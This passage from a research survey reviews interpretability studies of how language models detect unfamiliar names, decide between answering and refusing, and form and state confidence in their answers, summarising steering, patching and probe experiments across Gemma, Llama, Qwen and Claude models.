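For example, a feature that is active on 80% of unknown players and 5% of known ones scores 0.75 for players. If it scores 0.5 for songs and higher for films and cities, its overall score is the minimum, 0.5. Using the minimum favours features that work for all four types. Subtracting the unknown share from the known share instead gives the score for detecting known names.

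The best features of both kinds were in the middle layers. The known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name feature on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Both also seemed to work for kinds of names outside the search, such as companies and landmarks. As a further check, Ferrando and colleagues tried 283 songs released after August 2024, which the models should not have known:

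| Model | Unknown-name feature active | Known-name feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The difference is in the right direction for all three models, but the unknown-name feature missed between a quarter and almost half of the titles. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training text anyway.

Steering showed that the features can affect refusals. On questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name vector raised Gemma 2 2B's refusal rate to almost 100% for all four types. It also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name vector lowered the refusal rate only slightly, though it led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-name vector did not reduce refusals.

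These interventions were large, at about twice the length of the residual stream vector, and their effects were not always consistent. At a steering strength of 200, the model answered the Barnhorst question by saying it had no access to such information. At 500, within the range used in the main experiment, it described him as a professional soccer player. Changing the weights so that no component could write to the unknown-name direction greatly reduced refusals. This is better evidence that the model normally uses that direction, because the change added nothing artificial.

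The same features affect how the model recalls facts. Some attention heads carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name vector reduced this attention even when the name was known. The reduction was significantly larger than for random features in 9 of 10 comparisons in Gemma 2 2B and all 10 in Llama. In Gemma 2 9B, it was significantly larger in only 1 of 10, but the second-best unknown-name feature produced a significantly larger reduction in 9.

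Ferrando and colleagues found the features using autoencoders trained on the base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. Post-training therefore seems to have linked refusal to a distinction the network already made.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

The Anthropic researchers who traced the rhyming couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku also studied how the model handles unfamiliar names. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

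The researchers' account of the circuit has four steps:

1. Features that respond to almost any chat prompt activate a group of "can't answer" features, which promote an apology.
2. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. They also seem to be on by default, because a general feature for first names helps activate them.
3. A famous name, such as Michael Jordan, activates features specific to that person, which activate "known answer" features.
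4. The "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model says "Basketball".

The prompt about Michael Batkin doesn't activate the "known answer" features, so the model produces the apology. When the researchers activated those features artificially, the model named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they suppressed the features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of the answer.

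Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, whereas in Gemma 2 2B the unknown-name feature had the stronger effect of the two. The researchers also had to make their interventions much stronger than the features' natural activity, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism. The evidence comes from a few prompts, and their tracing method often fails on others.

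On this account, an invented name leaves the refusal in place, while a real name that is even slightly familiar can weaken it. This would explain the answer about Barnhorst if Gemma works the same way and his name was slightly familiar. An unknown-name signal that was too weak would explain the answer equally well.

### Recognising a name and knowing a fact

Claude also made an error that this circuit would lead us to expect. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Several "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy but inactive for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough in the Karpathy prompt, Claude declined to answer that prompt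 too.

The model recognised Karpathy's name, which switched off its refusal even though it couldn't name one of his papers. A signal based only on the name can't avoid this error, because it is the same for every question about a person. If a model knows someone's job but not their birthday, the signal will make it answer both questions or refuse both.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal that depends on the question. In a first-generation Gemma 2B chat model, they excluded refusals and compared activations at the end of prompts that the model went on to answer correctly or incorrectly. The best feature separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. This feature is closer to a signal that an answer is missing, but some of its predictive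 power could still come from unfamiliar names, which lead to more errors.

Errors about familiar subjects seem to be the hardest to prevent by training. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors that draw on what a model has learned about a subject from errors that don't. Models learned to refuse fairly well in cases where their errors didn't draw on such knowledge, because those errors had similar activations. This training carried over to only 28% of the errors that did draw on it. Training directly on those errors raised the figure only to 33%, because their activations varied too much between subjects to form a common pattern.

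### Is refusal the default in other models?

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested the default-refusal account on 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure ones and events after the models' training data ended. The last group is useful because a model can't have learned most of the answers. Kazei's most detailed results are for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Type of question | Right | Refused | Wrong |
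|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before the cutoff | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 147 | 246 |

The model refused only questions about recent events, and nearly all of those questions named a year. It answered all the obscure older questions, although it got two thirds of them wrong. For instance, when asked who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, it confidently named the wrong actor. The refusals therefore look more like a response to recent dates than to missing knowledge in general.

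Kazei searched the activations just before the first token for features that distinguished refusals from confabulations (confident wrong answers). Several features matched the style of a refusal, including hedging about the date, official-sounding politeness and apology. One promoted the word "As", which opens the model's usual refusal, "As of my knowledge cutoff". Steering with this feature changed the first token to a refusal opening in all 30 wrong answers tested.

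But only about a third of the replies that opened this way ended as refusals. The others hedged and then gave an answer. Kazei got about the same refusal rate by writing the opening words for the model without changing its activations, so the feature seems to control how the reply begins and little else. Steering strongly away from refusal turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, but 93% of correct answers stayed correct.

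Kazei found no comparable feature for confabulation. The features most associated with wrong answers reflected topic and phrasing. Kazei interprets confabulation in this model as ordinary answering with the fact missing, and refusal as a separate state that something has to trigger. But the search used one set of features at one layer, and these features captured only about half of the variation in the activations, so a marker of confabulation could exist elsewhere.

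Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions that it didn't get right, compared with 37% for Qwen. On PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying popularity, Llama refused 62.9% of questions and Qwen 1.7%, so Llama's refusals don't depend on recent dates. A probe of Llama's activations predicted right answers on PopQA 25 percentage points better than the question text did. The margin was still 21 points with refusals excluded, but only about 4 for Qwen. Llama therefore seems to carry information about whether it has the fact, as well as a tendency to refuse.

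Size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B is larger than this Llama model but had nearly the same margin as the smaller Qwen. Kazei suspects that post-training is the cause. Meta trained its Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they had answered confidently and wrongly, and Kazei found no equivalent in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. However, Ferrando and colleagues quote the Gemma 2 report on the benefits of training data that encouraged refusals. The models compared also differ in family as well as training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Kazei had not systematically checked the benchmark's answers, though the main refusal result held after regrading by a second model with web search.

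A larger study points to a different sequence of events inside the network. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on answerable and unanswerable questions. They measured the model's preference before the first token as the highest logit of any token that starts an answer, minus the highest logit of any token that starts a refusal:

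$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{refuse}}$$

The sign of the margin $\Delta$ correctly predicted whether the models would answer (positive) or refuse (negative) 97.6% of the time. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

Since the logits are sums, Nguyen and colleagues could divide $\Delta$ among attention heads and MLPs. They found that contributions towards answering built up through the first 80% of the layers, even when the model eventually refused. Contributions towards refusal came late and were often too weak to prevent an answer. When the researchers amplified the refusal components by up to three times, the models answered 20% of unanswerable questions, down from 30%, but refused about 42% of answerable ones, up from 32%. Even multiplying the components by 1,000 did not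 eliminate the unsupported answers.

A small classifier that read the components separately was right 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the sign of $\Delta$. The network therefore contained information about answerability that was lost when the contributions were added. Disabling the components that promoted answering made models answer more often rather than less often, apparently because these components also helped to tell the two kinds of question apart.

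This may be compatible with the Claude circuit, although the order looks reversed, with answering first and refusal as a late correction. Many of these questions were unanswerable because someone had removed a supporting document, or because nobody knows the answer. The names in them could still be familiar, and a circuit like Claude's would then already have switched refusal off.

Models usually attempt programming tasks even when they are impossible. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models 270 coding requests that no program could satisfy. The models wrote code with no real basis in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. Such code made up 23% of MiniMax-M3's responses but 90% of CodeLlama 7B's. The models rarely refused solvable requests, doing so in only one of 1,547 responses.

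Counts like these can't show whether refusal is the default. In the Claude study, "default" means that a circuit is active until something suppresses it, so a model with default refusal would still rarely refuse if almost any familiar word suppressed the circuit. Testing for a default requires interventions, which so far support default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a few prompts. Gemma's results are also consistent with default refusal, but they would look much the same if answering were the default and unfamiliar names triggered refusals. Qwen3-1.7B is the clearest apparent exception to default refusal.

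### Learning what to say about the unfamiliar

An experiment on an older model shows how post-training could produce such differences. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, started from the fact that some fine-tuning examples contain facts the base model never learned. The model can't easily connect these questions to their answers, but it can lower its loss by learning what sort of reply such questions tend to get. Kang and colleagues call this reply a "blind guess". If $s_i$ is the target for unfamiliar example $i$, the blind guess is the distribution

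$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Under log loss, this is the mix of replies in the unfamiliar examples. They hypothesised that a model falls back on this mix when a new question is unfamiliar.

They tested it by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the answers to unfamiliar examples were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and in another they were half B and half C. As new questions became less familiar, each model's predictions approached the mix of answers in its unfamiliar training examples. On familiar questions, both models favoured the right answer.

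With trivia questions, they compared three sets of target replies:

| Replies in the fine-tuning data | Behaviour on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | Mostly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, true answers for the rest | Mostly "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" replies, placed at random | A mix, with "I don't know" no more common than on familiar questions |

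The last two models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose refusals matched the gaps in its own knowledge learned to decline selectively. To learn this, it must have had some internal indication of which questions were unfamiliar.

Rewards had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options is then worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. When abstaining also cost 3 points, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining cost nothing, it abstained. With that second rule, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 60%. (A model's confidence among the possible answers also affects whether it abstains, separately from whether a name is familiar.)

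This suggests that a model learns to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". Much the same internal signal could lead to an apology after one kind of training and an invented birthday after another, which would fit the contrast between Llama and Qwen.

Training on unfamiliar facts can also damage the recall of familiar ones. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, fine-tuned three models on questions in which the share of unknown facts ranged from 0% to 100%. After long training, accuracy on held-out questions was about half as high with only unknown facts as with only known ones:

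| Model | Only known facts | Only unknown facts | Best result from steering one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 17.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0% | 19.1% | 22.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9% | 15.7% | 21.9% |

None of the models had learned to abstain, so they usually replaced the lost answers with false ones. The last column shows the results when Dimakopoulos and colleagues steered the models trained only on unknown facts. The model trained on known facts could also answer questions about 72% to 87% of the facts recovered by the leading features. Some of the lost facts were therefore still stored in the network but had become hard to retrieve. Steering pushed activations well past their levels in the models trained on known facts, so it didn't just reverse the damage.

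A model can thus fail to recall a fact that it still stores. A signal that the subject is familiar would then be correct, but the answer could still be wrong.

### Does familiarity follow frequency?

These studies define familiarity by the model's performance and don't count how often a name occurs in the training data. Ferrando and colleagues call a name unknown when the model gets the facts about it wrong, and Kang and colleagues measure unfamiliarity by how badly the base model does on the question. Frequent exposure to a name is still the obvious explanation for familiarity. Rare facts do produce more errors, partly because a model can't infer arbitrary facts from anything else.

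The known-name features were active on 6% to 22% of songs released after the cutoff, so they can't depend only on how often a name occurred. "20 Angry Men" activated the unknown-name feature even though its words are very common, so the features must respond to the combination of words.

The features might only measure how predictable a name's tokens are. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found correlations between −0.000 and 0.067, which they consider negligible. But the features are inactive on nearly all tokens, so the correlations would be small even if the features did track predictability. The known-name feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on 0.6% of tokens. If it were simply on or off, a correlation of 0.067 would mean that those tokens were nearly 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than average. The evidence against this explanation is stronger for the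 same model's unknown-name feature, whose correlation was zero.

Even a perfect count of how often a person's name appears in the training data would not measure how often each fact about them appears. Karpathy's name appears in a great deal of text about AI, but any one of his papers appears in much less. A direct test would need a model with public training data, so that researchers could count names and facts separately and see which count better predicts when the features activate.

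## Where does a model's stated confidence come from?

A user can ask a chatbot how sure it is of a claim, but can't inspect its activations to see whether a name is familiar to it. The model generates its answer to that question like any other text, so "I'm 90% sure" might draw on signals inside the network or only repeat how people usually talk about their confidence.

### Asking a model to mark its own answers

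Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried two ways of getting a confidence score from Anthropic's base models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. In one, the model answered a question and was then given the question again, with its own answer labelled as a proposed answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". They used the probability the model gave to "(A)" as its score and called it P(True).

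P(True) avoids the problem that one answer can have many wordings, because the model only chooses between two tokens. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Twenty worked examples made it reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were then much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. The examples improved discrimination less than calibration, so they seem mainly to have taught the model how to use the scale.

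Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped on tasks with short answers. For a question about the third president of the United States, the list might contain Thomas Jefferson twice and three other names once each. The list shows the model how much its answers vary, and the improvement suggests that it could not fully recover this information from a single answer.

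Smaller models' answers were easier for models of every size to judge. A likely reason is that a model's own errors are the ones it rates as plausible.

The other score, P(IK), is the probability that "I know" the answer, which the model predicts from the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, added an extra output to the network and trained the model to predict what share would be right. They also tried training models to state a percentage in words, but early experiments showed no major gains. Because P(IK) is read from the added output, it is closer to a probe reading than to something a chatbot would say, although, unlike a probe, it was trained by adjusting the whole network.

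The AUROC on new questions depended heavily on the training tasks:

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths | 0.624 | 0.752 |

On other tasks, the trivia-trained model kept some of its ability to rank questions but lost most of its calibration. On story completion, it gave low scores to almost everything.

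P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. The largest model estimated an 18% chance of correctly naming the state whose rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. With a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt, the score rose to 78%, although the training had used only questions without added context. On maths problems, correct hints raised the score more than misleading ones did, and hints for a different problem lowered it.

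A model could still do well at this by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with the same design but different training text, using only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the questions only it could answer and 0.41 on those only model B could answer. Model B's average was 0.48 on the questions only it could answer and 0.41 on model A's. Part of the score was therefore specific to each model, but the difference averaged only about six percentage points.

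In a further test, a classifier built from B was better than one built from A at predicting which questions B could answer, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.85. But the two did equally well at predicting which questions A could answer.

### Two questions about the source

These scores don't show what happens inside a network when a user asks for a confidence rating. They leave open two separate questions, when the network computes its confidence and what that confidence is based on.

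The network might assess its confidence only when someone asks, using the question and answer. Alternatively, it might evaluate an answer as soon as the answer is complete, store the result in the activations at that point, and retrieve it when asked.

A model's stated confidence could be a readout of the token probabilities that produced the answer. Neuroscientists who study decisions call this kind of confidence first-order, because one signal drives both the choice and the confidence in it. Second-order confidence comes from a separate evaluation that draws on partly different information. People seem to make a similar evaluation when they can't recall a name but can tell that a suggested name is wrong.

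Any combination of these answers is possible. For example, a network could store a copy of its token probabilities, or it could make a separate evaluation only when asked for one.

### What the line break holds

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated both questions in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers. Their prompt contained a trivia question and a short answer that the model had given earlier, followed by a line break and instructions to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:", after which the model wrote its rating. The ratings were moderately informative, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

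Because the model can attend only to earlier text, the activations at the line break can reflect the question and the answer but not the later request for a rating. If confidence information at the line break affects the rating, the network must have computed it before the request.

The researchers first tried steering with a vector computed as the difference in average activations between the 25 answers with the highest ratings and the 25 with the lowest. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector couldn't simply mark the difference between right and wrong. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the strongest effect at layers 21–25. At the final colon the effect peaked later, at layers 30–35, as expected if the information moves from the line break to the colon. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

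They then used patching on 200 answers that the model had rated highly. When they replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other answers, removing the information about what the answer was, the ratings fell to the bottom of the scale. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in a single layer, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring those at the next token recovered none.

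Swapping activations between questions gave the clearest result. When a highly rated answer received the line-break activations of a poorly rated one, its rating fell, and the reverse swap raised the poorly rated answer's rating. These changes were larger than those from swaps between answers with similar ratings. The question and answer in the prompt stayed the same, so the line-break activations must contain information about confidence that transfers from one question to another.

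Finally, the researchers blocked attention between particular positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9:

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| From the final colon to the question and answer | about 10% |
| From the final colon to the token after the line break (control) | about 10% |
| From the final colon to the line break | about 21% |
| From the line break to the answer | about 20% |

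Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer had no more effect than the control, so the model does not seem to compute the rating from scratch at the colon. Information moved from the answer to the line break at layers 22–28, and from the line break to the colon at layers 30–36.

This doesn't completely rule out computation on request, because the model could also evaluate the answer while processing the tokens of the request and pass the result on. In a test with the longer prompt, 50% of ratings changed when no later token could attend to the last token of the answer, and 20% changed when only the line break could. The line break therefore seems to be a major route for the information but not the only one. Kumaran and colleagues describe stored confidence as the dominant mechanism, with others possibly contributing.

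The main pattern held on maths and exam questions, in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, though some results were weaker. On the exam questions, the swaps produced only a trend that wasn't statistically significant. Replacing the line-break activations with averages disrupted Gemma's ratings but not Magistral's, probably because Magistral's reasoning trace held much of the same information.

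It is also less certain that the network evaluates answers while writing them. In the main experiments, Gemma was reading an answer it had produced under a different prompt, which had asked for a rating from the start. The new prompt began by mentioning an answer "you previously provided", which may itself suggest that a judgement will follow. The experiments do show that the network evaluates an answer before it is explicitly asked to. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether this is introspection in any strong sense.

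### More than a readout of token probabilities

To test the first-order account, Kumaran and colleagues calculated six measures from the probabilities of the answer's tokens: the average, the lowest, the highest, the variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these measures explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%. For comparison, the ratings Gemma had given in the earlier run explained 40%.

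Interventions just before the answer are also evidence against the idea that stated confidence is a simple readout of token probabilities. The activations at that position determine the probabilities of the answer's first token, so changing them should affect the rating if it depends on those probabilities. But steering them, restoring them and replacing them with averages all had no effect on the rating.

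However, the 38% comes from layer 40, while steering and swaps at the line break worked best at layers 21–26. Some of the information the probe found may therefore have no effect on the rating.

The six measures also cover only the wording the model chose, so they leave out its semantic confidence. A model that stored its semantic confidence would look second-order in this analysis, even though that confidence would come from the distribution that produced the answer. This is a realistic possibility, since the semantic entropy probes of Kossen and colleagues could predict, before a model had written a word, how much its answers would vary in meaning.

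A separate evaluation is not necessarily a better one. The average token probability separated Gemma's right and wrong answers slightly better than its ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of the smaller Gemma 3 4B, also reports that token entropy separates right from wrong answers substantially better than stated confidence does. Much of what the ratings add to token probabilities may therefore have little to do with whether an answer is correct.

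Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that the extra part reflects how ready a model is to commit to its answer. Models answered a question, rated the answer, and later decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". In four models without reasoning training, the ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 for ratings in words and 0.20 for numerical ratings, but only 0.02 for token probabilities. An earlier study by the same group, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), had linked internal confidence signals to decisions about whether to answer.

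That result could simply mean that the model withholds every answer it has rated below some threshold. The ratings would then predict its decisions very well even if they contained only evidence about correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that they shared with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted the model's decisions, but it predicted correctness at close to chance. A model's evaluation of its answer can thus differ from the token probabilities without adding much evidence about whether the answer is true.

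### Which errors does a model catch?

A separate evaluation should be most useful when the answer is wrong. Even without one, a first-order system can detect some of its own errors. If its most probable answer has a probability of only 0.3, it can read out this number and conclude that the answer is probably wrong. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that such a system can't detect its errors because it has already given its most probable answer. But a first-order system can't distinguish between answers that had the same probability, so the useful test is whether a model's judgements follow its token probabilities.

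Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, always taking the most probable token, and got 75.5% right. When it was then prompted to check each answer, it marked 98% of its right answers as correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

In a batch of 1,000 answers, 755 would be right and 245 wrong. Gemma would reject about 15 of the right answers and 78 of the wrong ones, so 84% of its rejections would be justified. It would confirm about 740 right answers and 167 wrong ones, so 82% of the confirmed answers would be right, only slightly more than the 75.5% before the check.

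The researchers then took only the wrong answers and asked what predicted which of them Gemma would reject:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.48 |
| Stated confidence | 0.74 |
| Activations at the line break | 0.96 |

Token probabilities were no better than chance, which is strong evidence against the simplest first-order account. The line break came before the instruction to check the answer, so the network's verdict was largely fixed by then. But these figures measure only how well one of the model's judgements predicts another. Every answer in the comparison was wrong, and the 0.96 doesn't help find the 68% of errors that Gemma confirmed.

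Letting Gemma correct itself raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. It changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the replacements were right. Its stated confidence didn't predict which replacements were right (AUROC 0.52), and its activations predicted this only weakly (0.61).

To test whether the line break affects error detection, the researchers used a measure called d′. It converts the shares of right and wrong answers that the model confirms into positions on a standard bell curve and takes the difference:

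$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{right answers confirmed}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{wrong answers confirmed})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and a d′ of zero means that the model confirms right and wrong answers equally often. On 1,000 test questions, replacing the answer's tokens with averages cut d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line-break activations at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss.

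Removing the line-break activations alone had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. At layer 27, removing the last token's activations reduced d′ to 0.82, and removing both reduced it to 0.31. The line break can thus supply most of the information the model needs to detect errors, but the model doesn't depend on it.

### Bad answers or hard questions?

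A network that recognised hard questions could reject more of the answers to them without evaluating any answer. Kadavath and colleagues had the same problem with P(IK).

The best evidence against this explanation comes from wrong answers that Gemma hadn't written. Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write three wrong answers to each of 1,929 questions. Gemma confirmed 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of the unrelated ones. The questions were the same in all three cases, so Gemma must have been responding to the answers.

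Gemma confirmed 59% of its own wrong answers in the same test, even though the prompt attributed every answer to "the candidate". This comparison is less reliable because the questions Gemma got wrong are harder on average, but the result fits the earlier finding that a model's own errors are the hardest for it to recognise.

The researchers also estimated how reliably Gemma could answer each question by sampling 20 answers. The line-break activations improved predictions even after the researchers accounted for this estimate. They also report that the probe for rejecting an answer and the probe for knowing the answer had weight vectors almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.007, where 0 is exactly a right angle. They conclude that the two signals are independent.

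The cosine is weak evidence for this. If two numbers in the activations always rise and fall together, one probe could read only the first and another only the second. The probes' weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), would be at right angles, but their predictions would be identical.

In Qwen 2.5 7B, apparent error detection seems to depend heavily on the question's difficulty. When the answer's tokens were replaced by averages, d′ fell only from 1.44 to 0.83, so more than half of the apparent error detection remained. Kumaran and colleagues think this probably reflects information in the question about its difficulty.

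Difficulty may also explain why activations weakly predicted which errors Gemma could fix. In the test that controlled for how well Gemma knew the answer, adding the line-break activations raised the AUROC for predicting a correct second answer from 0.915 to 0.934. The test probably covered many more answers than the 856 changed ones, because both figures are far above 0.61. Activations predicted successful corrections much better for answers written by GPT-4o, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86. But Gemma had answered most of those questions correctly on its own, so a probe could do well by recognising the easy ones.

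A general signal that an error is fixable should carry over to other tasks. The researchers trained similar probes on a task in which Gemma judged whether one sentence follows from another. A probe trained on trivia had an AUROC of only 0.55 on that task, and one trained on the sentence task scored 0.48 on trivia. The 0.61 is therefore evidence of at most a weak signal specific to trivia.

The study covers two models and short answers, which are typically one to three tokens long in the trivia task. A long reply makes many claims, some right and some wrong, and it is unclear how a network would store an evaluation of each one.

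### When internal and stated confidence differ

Even if a network holds good information about its accuracy, its stated confidence may not reflect it. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that this is why stated confidence is so often wrong. They studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

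Each model gave a confidence rating before it answered, and in a separate prompt it answered the question 50 times. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe of the activations at the end of the answering prompt predicted how often the model would be right with an $R^2$ of 0.55. Another probe predicted its stated confidence with an $R^2$ of 0.85. The two probes' weight vectors were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

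The cosine alone would again be weak evidence, but Miao and Ungar ran stronger tests. They found ten directions in the activations that together predicted accuracy, then tried to predict stated confidence from those directions alone. In the layer where this worked best, the directions explained about 6% of the variance in stated confidence. In the earlier example of two numbers that rise and fall together, either number would have predicted the other perfectly, so this test supports a real separation between how the activations encode accuracy and stated confidence.

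The separation depends on the prompt, though. When Miao and Ungar's prompt asked only for a rating, the direction from low to high confidence in the model's activations was partly aligned with the direction from low to high accuracy, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They call this reversal "reasoning contamination" and suggest that working on a problem interferes with judging it. But the second prompt asked for the rating first, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the cause must lie in how the network processes the request.

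Miao and Ungar also built a steering vector from prompts that told the model how confident to be. One of them told the model to assume that it was probably wrong. Adding or subtracting the vector moved Mistral's average stated confidence on maths problems from 65% to as high as 99% or as low as 23%. They then used the accuracy probe to set a target for each problem and steered the rating towards it:

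| Model | ECE of stated confidence | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9% | 3.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 10.7% |

They conclude that the models have the knowledge needed for accurate ratings but fail to use it when giving them. The results show that the activations contain useful information about accuracy and that steering can change the ratings. It is less clear that the network holds an estimate of its own accuracy. The researchers trained the probe on answers they had marked, and it might have learned to recognise hard types of problem. Steering would have improved calibration just as well in that case.

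These findings are compatible with the evidence for a stored evaluation, because a rating given before the answer can't be based on an evaluation the network makes after answering.

Parts of the network may also push ratings up just before the model writes them. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two models with 3 billion parameters, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, which rated their confidence in their answers after giving them. They selected cases in which the model gave its own wrong answer a higher rating than the right answer substituted for it. In these cases, a small set of MLPs and attention heads, mostly in middle and late layers, raised the rating at the last position before the model wrote it. Cutting fewer than 1% of the network's connections removed 74–79% of the preference for high ratings.

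Most of the leading components were the same across question sets, so they seem to raise confidence ratings in general. A network could therefore store a reasonable evaluation of its answer and still output too high a number. Weakening these components lowered the Qwen model's expected calibration error (ECE) on one dataset from 0.49 to 0.11. This doesn't show that the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones any better, because ECE also falls if every rating moves towards the average accuracy.

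A model's stated confidence also depends on the form of the request. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it replied in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number. It usually chose the highest number whatever the situation, so its ratings carried very little information.

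Ratings also depend on who appears to have written the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, whether or not it was right. Models rated some wrong answers close to zero when the answers were attributed to the user but up to 60% when they were attributed to the model. A rating based only on how well the answer fits the question would have been the same in both cases.

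## Do current models hold back when they are unsure, and what does training change?

A model can act on its uncertainty by declining to answer, without stating a percentage. Unfamiliar names sometimes trigger a refusal, but many hard questions contain only familiar names. A broader test is whether models decline more often when they have little confidence in a particular answer, and whether the answers they withhold would have been wrong.

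### A quiz with a way out

Dharshan Kumaran and four co-authors ran such a test in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). They turned SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, into a quiz with four options per question. The wrong options ranged from plausible to absurd, such as "Golden Gate" for a question about the winner of an engineering award.

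In the first phase, four models had to choose one of four options for each of 1,000 questions. The researchers recalibrated the probability of the chosen option on separate questions and used the result as the model's confidence. In the second phase, they gave the models the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. They warned in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had a correct answer.

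The order of the phases matters. A fifth option takes probability away from the other four, so confidence measured with it present would already reflect the decision that the researchers wanted to predict. The table gives the results per 1,000 questions:

| Model | Right when it had to answer | Right when it could abstain | Wrong when it could abstain | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 637 | 300 | 134 | 566 |
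| Gemma 3 27B | 551 | 416 | 312 | 272 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 677 | 138 | 42 | 820 |
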